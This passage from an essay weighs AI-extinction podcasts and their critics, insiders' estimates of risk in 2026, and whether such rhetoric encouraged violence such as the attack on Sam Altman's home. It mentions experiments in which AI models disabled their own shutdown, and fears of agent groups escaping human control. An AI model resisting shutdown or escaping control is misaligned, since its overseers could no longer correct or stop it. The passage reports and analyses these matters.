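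Together, these critics make a serious case. A language model produces text, and an AI agent is ordinary software that acts on that text. If an agent does harm, somebody gave it access to the systems it damaged, and somebody can revoke that access or sue. Nobody has demonstrated how these products could lead to a machine that can outplan all of humanity. AI companies benefit when people assume they could, because a product that might end the world sounds extremely valuable. A podcast that repeats this assumption every week gives the companies free advertising, even if its host dislikes them.

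This case is weakened as AI products get closer to the machine in question. Casado expected only incremental progress in 2024 and was wrong. Kaplan himself compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but he thinks agents can do harm. Shapira worries about agents too. He told the Frame fellows that groups of AI agents working together were "all fun and games" until they did it at a level above human intelligence, when people would be unable to take back control. He and Kaplan disagree about whether people will always be able to withdraw a faulty agent. Jeffrey Ladish's experiments, in which models disabled their own shutdown, are more relevant to that question than any estimate of P(doom).

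Kaplan also attacks a claim that Shapira doesn't make. Shapira thinks intelligence can probably exist without consciousness, and his argument depends on an AI pursuing a goal, not on it resenting being exploited. Kaplan's objection applies better to Sherman's argument about curiosity.

Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, is just as sure as Kaplan that AI won't exterminate humanity. But he thinks what the technology companies are actually doing is bad enough, and that the idea of extinction may help the movement against them. Judging the extinction argument by how many people repeat it is therefore risky, because some of its allies may find it useful without believing it.

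### Would a neutral host be more accurate?

Shapira responds to the charge of alarmism by saying that calm presenters are the inaccurate ones. He told the fellows that AI media have a "missing mood", and that people who think humanity may be about to die should sound like it. If many people who build AI think it has a real chance of killing everyone, a host who treats the idea as one odd opinion among several does give listeners a false impression.

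A neutral host can report what insiders believe without adopting their belief. In mid-September 2026, Brian Lehrer's public radio programme on WNYC spent an hour on the warnings under the title *AI Doomsday?*. One journalist discussed the uproar, and another explained what governments could do to prevent a disaster. Listeners could learn that the danger was worth taking seriously without the host putting its probability at 50%.

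Veronica, a Frame fellow who had worked on autonomous ships for the US military, told Shapira that her videos didn't engage people as well when she tried to show both sides. Her experience helps explain why the most forceful shows stand out, but it also suggests that hosts have a reason to be forceful whether or not their claims are accurate.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September allowed a comparison between the podcasts' claims and opinion inside the AI companies. According to Merchant, Coxon said that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic believed there was a decent chance their AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the companies weren't acting responsibly. This made For Humanity's "2-10 years" sound much less eccentric. Within days, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had given his figure of over 10% within a decade.

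Company leaders then talked about slowing down. Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and by 15 September the news site Tangle had run the headline "AI leaders call for a slowdown". Two days later, in *Should We Take the AI Doomers Seriously?*, Tangle's founder, Saul (2026), and two colleagues discussed whether AI was an existential threat. President Trump, by contrast, called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported.

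The hosts had been closer to insiders than many of their critics assumed. Ladish had told Sherman in June that engineers at the AI companies were uneasy, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the idea of being able to slow down or pause. Still, the insiders' numbers don't match the hosts'. "Over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and a "decent chance" could mean almost anything. Hubinger's figure supports Shapira's claim that 10% is a reasonable place to stop. It doesn't particularly support his 50%, and it supports Sherman's 75–80% within five years even less.

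Experts outside those two companies were still divided. Picture Me Coding's *Are We All Going To Die?* linked to Amodei's essay, an article in which the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan called superintelligence science fiction, and a report that Yann LeCun had no concerns about human extinction and considered Amodei deluded. The hosts concluded that maybe some of us will die, but not all of us.

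Coxon's warning is strong evidence against the claim that the danger is a "hoax", because people don't usually give up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies for something they know to be false. It is weaker evidence that he is right. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI has seen how a superintelligence behaves, and Coxon was describing his colleagues' beliefs without having surveyed them. Many of those colleagues learned about the danger from the same writers and online communities as Shapira did, so their views are only partly independent of his. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are also more likely to go and work for an AI company.

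The insiders' alarm should still count as some evidence of danger, and it has to if their calm was a reason for Liam Robins to worry less in 2025. But Shapira can't treat Coxon's warning as much confirmation if he was right to tell Robins that inside access hardly matters.

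## Could this kind of talk encourage violence?

There is no public evidence that either podcast has caused violence, but the worry isn't far-fetched. In November 2025 a man Sherman had interviewed allegedly threatened to murder people at OpenAI. In April 2026 another man, who had written about "our impending extinction", allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. By then Sherman had lost his job at the Center for AI Safety for talking about people destroying AI laboratories.

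### "Burn them down"

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) knew that Sherman used strong language when it hired him. Its May 2025 announcement quoted him as saying that extinction from AI meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered." Critics then circulated a compilation of clips from his podcast, and CAIS dismissed him. The exact date is unclear, but he left within about six months of his appointment, and people discussing the dismissal still called him a recent hire.

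Accounts of Sherman's remark differ. His defenders took him to be predicting that the public would try to destroy the laboratories if it understood the risk. The technology investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, wrote that CAIS's national spokesperson, the role Sherman held, had said people should "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down." Tan's quotation begins at "walk", so it leaves out the word that would show whether Sherman was predicting this ("would") or recommending it ("should").

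Effective altruists argued online about whether CAIS had been right. Some thought it had punished its new spokesperson for being candid and made his critics seem right. One compared him to someone who says a small accidental nuclear explosion would be better than a large one and is then accused of wanting a small one. Another reread CAIS's statement on X and concluded that CAIS had either given in to public pressure or failed to vet him. A few thought somebody should say such things, but perhaps not somebody whose employer needs allies to get laws passed.

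The other side argued that a broadcaster's audience includes a few people who are impressionable, unwell or already inclined to violence, and that they might take the words further than the speaker meant. One commenter said this had already happened, citing as many as six killings by people from the fringes of the rationalist community.

Even if Sherman was only making a prediction, it was an awkward one, because his podcast exists to help the public understand the risk. If people who understood the risk would burn down the laboratories, the show's success would lead to arson, and a listener who thinks he already understands may wonder why he hasn't done anything. Sherman could have avoided this problem by adding that violence would be wrong and wouldn't work.

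### What US law forbids

One of Sherman's defenders cited *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. Under that ruling, a government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

Sherman's remark almost certainly doesn't meet this test for incitement, even if he said "should". He was talking on a recorded podcast that people play at home on different days, and he doesn't appear to have named a time or told anyone in particular to act.

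But the test limits what a government may punish, and it deliberately protects a lot of reckless speech. An employer or a listener can reasonably ask for more care. The requirement that the danger be imminent also makes most sense if other people have time to argue back, but someone who listens alone for months may never hear the reply.

### A guest who renounced nonviolence

Days after one commenter warned about unstable listeners, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of Sam Kirchner, an activist. Kirchner had been a guest on For Humanity in October 2024, in an episode called "Go to Jail to Stop AI". He had co-founded Stop AI, a small group, separate from PauseAI, that blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

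Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of the movement, reports that he argued a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead. The show promoted the episode with his words "I'm willing to DIE for this." Two months later Sherman released *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a documentary made with the group. About 60,000 people watched it.

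In November 2025 Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. On 21 November he failed to appear in court and disappeared, leaving his phone and laptop behind. Callers told the police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people. The police were still looking for him in early December.

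Sherman publicly begged Kirchner not to do anything violent. He wrote that violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". He also removed the interview and the documentary from YouTube and the podcast platforms.

Kirchner was already organising blockades when he came on the show, so the interview didn't make him an activist. But it gave him an audience, and its promotion presented his readiness to die as a reason to watch. His argument about criminal records defended peaceful lawbreaking, but it applies equally to worse crimes, because no punishment matters to someone who expects to be dead in a few years. A careful interviewer would have asked him what he would refuse to do. Sherman has since taken the episode down, which keeps it from new viewers but also makes it harder to check whether he asked Kirchner that question.

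### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. He faced charges including attempted murder and arson. According to Fortune (2026), a federal complaint alleges that he meant to kill Altman and was carrying a manifesto that listed other AI executives. Two days after the attack, someone fired shots at the house for reasons that aren't clear.

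The evidence that Moreno-Gama feared extinction is strong. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported for the Associated Press that court documents contain the phrase "our impending extinction". Moreno-Gama had also published six long posts on Substack between January and March. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he praised the Warrior, who is willing to die for his ideas and "willing to kill too".

PauseAI says he had only a slight connection with the group, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. Tan says he had six "community roles" in PauseAI, which suggests closer involvement. Both accounts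 could be true, since a role on Discord may be only a label attached to a user's name.

No evidence seems to have emerged that Moreno-Gama watched or listened to Doom Debates or For Humanity. The closest thing to a link is that the notes to Doom Debates' *How an AI Doomer Sees The World* invited listeners to join PauseAI's Discord server, where the show had its own channel. He apparently used that server, so he could have come across the show there, as could anyone else who joined.

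Altman first connected the attack with a critical profile in *The New Yorker*, which he called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. Nothing reported about Moreno-Gama's writing supports that theory, and it shows how easily people can blame words they already resented after an attack. Altman also blamed a moment of "great anxiety" about AI, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026), and this fits the evidence much better.

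People are angry about AI for reasons besides fear of extinction. Fortune (2026) lists its effects on jobs and the environment, its use in war, and lawsuits that blame chatbots for deaths. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 rounds into the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson's house while his eight-year-old son was inside. Gibson had supported a data centre, and a note left at the scene read "No Data Centers". The shooting suggests that data centres, which For Humanity now covers more often, aren't necessarily a safer subject than extinction.

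The journalist Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June that factory workers who faced automation in the twentieth century mostly had unions to bargain for them. Office workers today usually don't, and she thinks they will express their anger in other ways, sometimes violently. PauseAI made a similar point after the attack, warning that people with legitimate concerns and no peaceful way to express them are more likely to act alone. This is plausible, though PauseAI organises peaceful protests and so has an interest in making the argument. A peaceful outlet isn't always enough, since Moreno-Gama had access to such a group for two years and Kirchner had helped to found one.

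### Did Yudkowsky call for violence?

A few days after the attack, Shapira asked on X for someone to argue that people like him had called for violence. John Alioto, an engineer who has built AI systems for 25 years, accepted. Their debate, which Shapira published as *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, was mostly about one paragraph of Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*.

In that paragraph, Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike."

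Alioto argued that recommending an airstrike on a data centre is violent rhetoric, even if the strike would be legal and justified, because it would kill the people who work there. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had made no exception for civilians or allies, so on a literal reading the United States could bomb Paris because France hadn't signed. He would have written "sufficient enforcement" instead, which an angry reader would be less likely to misinterpret. He also thought violent language hurts the people who use it. He said people still respect Carl Sagan, who opposed nuclear weapons with arguments, but not the Weather Underground, which planted bombs.

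Alioto was careful not to blame Yudkowsky or Shapira for the attack. He said several times that only the person who breaks the law is responsible.

Shapira replied that every serious law ultimately depends on force. He argued that if a guard shoots a man trying to plant a bomb in the Hoover Dam, the people who supported guarding the dam haven't called for violence. In the same way, he said, Yudkowsky was proposing a treaty, and the airstrike was what would happen if somebody ignored every warning and broke it. Shapira expected that nobody would dare to break it if the major powers signed. He said Yudkowsky had been so explicit because a government that expected to profit from superintelligence might happily pay a billion-dollar fine, so a treaty backed only by mild sanctions would fail.

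This distinction between a state enforcing a treaty and a man attacking a house is sound, and Alioto accepted it. Shapira did best when he asked whether Alioto would have objected to "sufficient enforcement" if everyone understood that it might include an airstrike. Alioto said he would have agreed with it, so they were disagreeing about wording more than policy. The vaguer wording has a drawback, because voters deserve to know what a treaty might require.

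Alioto's best point was that Shapira kept describing an attack on a country that had broken the treaty, while Yudkowsky's paragraph refers to a country that never joined it and so couldn't break it. Shapira conceded part of this, saying that if only the United States and China signed and then bombed Russia or France, one could call that lawless and excessively violent. His comparison with ordinary law requires an authority that the target has some reason to recognise, and Yudkowsky's paragraph doesn't identify one.

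Alioto also accused the doomers of a double standard. He said they can trace a long chain of events from today's chatbots to the end of the world, but find it absurd that talk of airstrikes could lead to violence in a few steps. That is a fair complaint about anyone who rules that out. But only a government can carry out an airstrike, so it would be an odd inspiration for a lone attacker. He seems more likely to be moved by the belief that a few companies are about to kill his family, and he would still believe that if Yudkowsky had written "sufficient enforcement" instead of mentioning airstrikes.

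Just before the end, Shapira raised a harder problem, the argument by the writer Sarah Haider and others that anyone with a high P(doom) should logically condone attacks on AI companies. Alioto at first called the argument valid, but rejected it "categorically" once Shapira made clear that he meant attacks like the one on Altman's home. Shapira rejected it too, but neither man properly explained where the logic fails, which is what a frightened listener most needs to hear.

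When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking data centres himself, he replied that nobody who saw the headline would conclude that AI had been stopped. Tan, who quotes this reply, complains that it is a strategic objection to violence and not a moral one. But Yudkowsky had also condemned violence repeatedly when he debated the anonymous 47F, and a practical argument may reach people whom a moral one doesn't. By Tan's own account, Moreno-Gama had described himself as a consequentialist who cared more about results than intentions.

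The practical argument against violence is strong. Killing an executive would not stop his company or its rivals from working on AI, and it would make it harder for politicians to side with people who want a treaty. But this argument won't deter someone who is convinced his own attack would succeed, so listeners need the moral objection as well.

### What the hosts and PauseAI tell listeners

Shapira described the attack as tragic, with no excuse and no silver lining. In the notes to the Alioto debate, he answered the charge by writing that doomers do act as if there is an urgent risk of extinction, but that neither he nor the movement's leaders call for lawless violence. They do accept force as a last resort against someone who egregiously violates an established policy. He held a second debate that month, with the short seller Steven Balik, who called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", according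 to the show's notes. The debate ended with a segment on calming things down.

PauseAI wished Altman and his family safety and peace, and called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for". It banned Moreno-Gama after his arrest. A moderator began deleting his messages, which the group says is a normal part of a ban, but stopped after realising that investigators might need them.

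These statements are clear, but listeners could miss them. Shapira's is in an episode about violence, and Sherman's plea was a message to one man. Someone who sees only a short clip, or the notes from that same April in which Shapira wrote that "we're all about to die", sees the alarm but not the condemnation of violence. The hosts could easily fix this by explaining in a sentence or two why violence is wrong and useless whenever they give their P(doom).

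### What research can and can't establish

In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors raised support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. That fits the warning that broadcasters should consider their most volatile listeners as well as the average one. But the experiments tested politicians' metaphors about fighting, not sincere claims that everyone may die, and very few people who tell a survey that violence is sometimes justified ever attack anyone.

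Attacks themselves are too rare for this kind of experiment. Suppose a show has 100,000 regular listeners, and each would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of committing an attack in a given year. On average, there would be one attack every ten years, or one every five years if the show doubled the risk. Neither a single attack nor several years without one would show whether the risk had doubled.

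It is also hard to tell from an attacker's reading what led to the attack. Moreno-Gama recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book to others on PauseAI's server, but many other people have read it and hurt nobody. We would need to know what he would have done without the book to tell whether it made a difference, and even he may not know that. These shows may also prevent some violence by giving frightened people something lawful to do, but nobody has measured that effect either.

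A randomised test could at least compare ways of presenting the danger. Some viewers would watch Shapira make his usual case, and others would watch the same case with an extra minute on why he rejects violence. If the first group approved of attacks more, the hosts would know that the extra minute was worth including.
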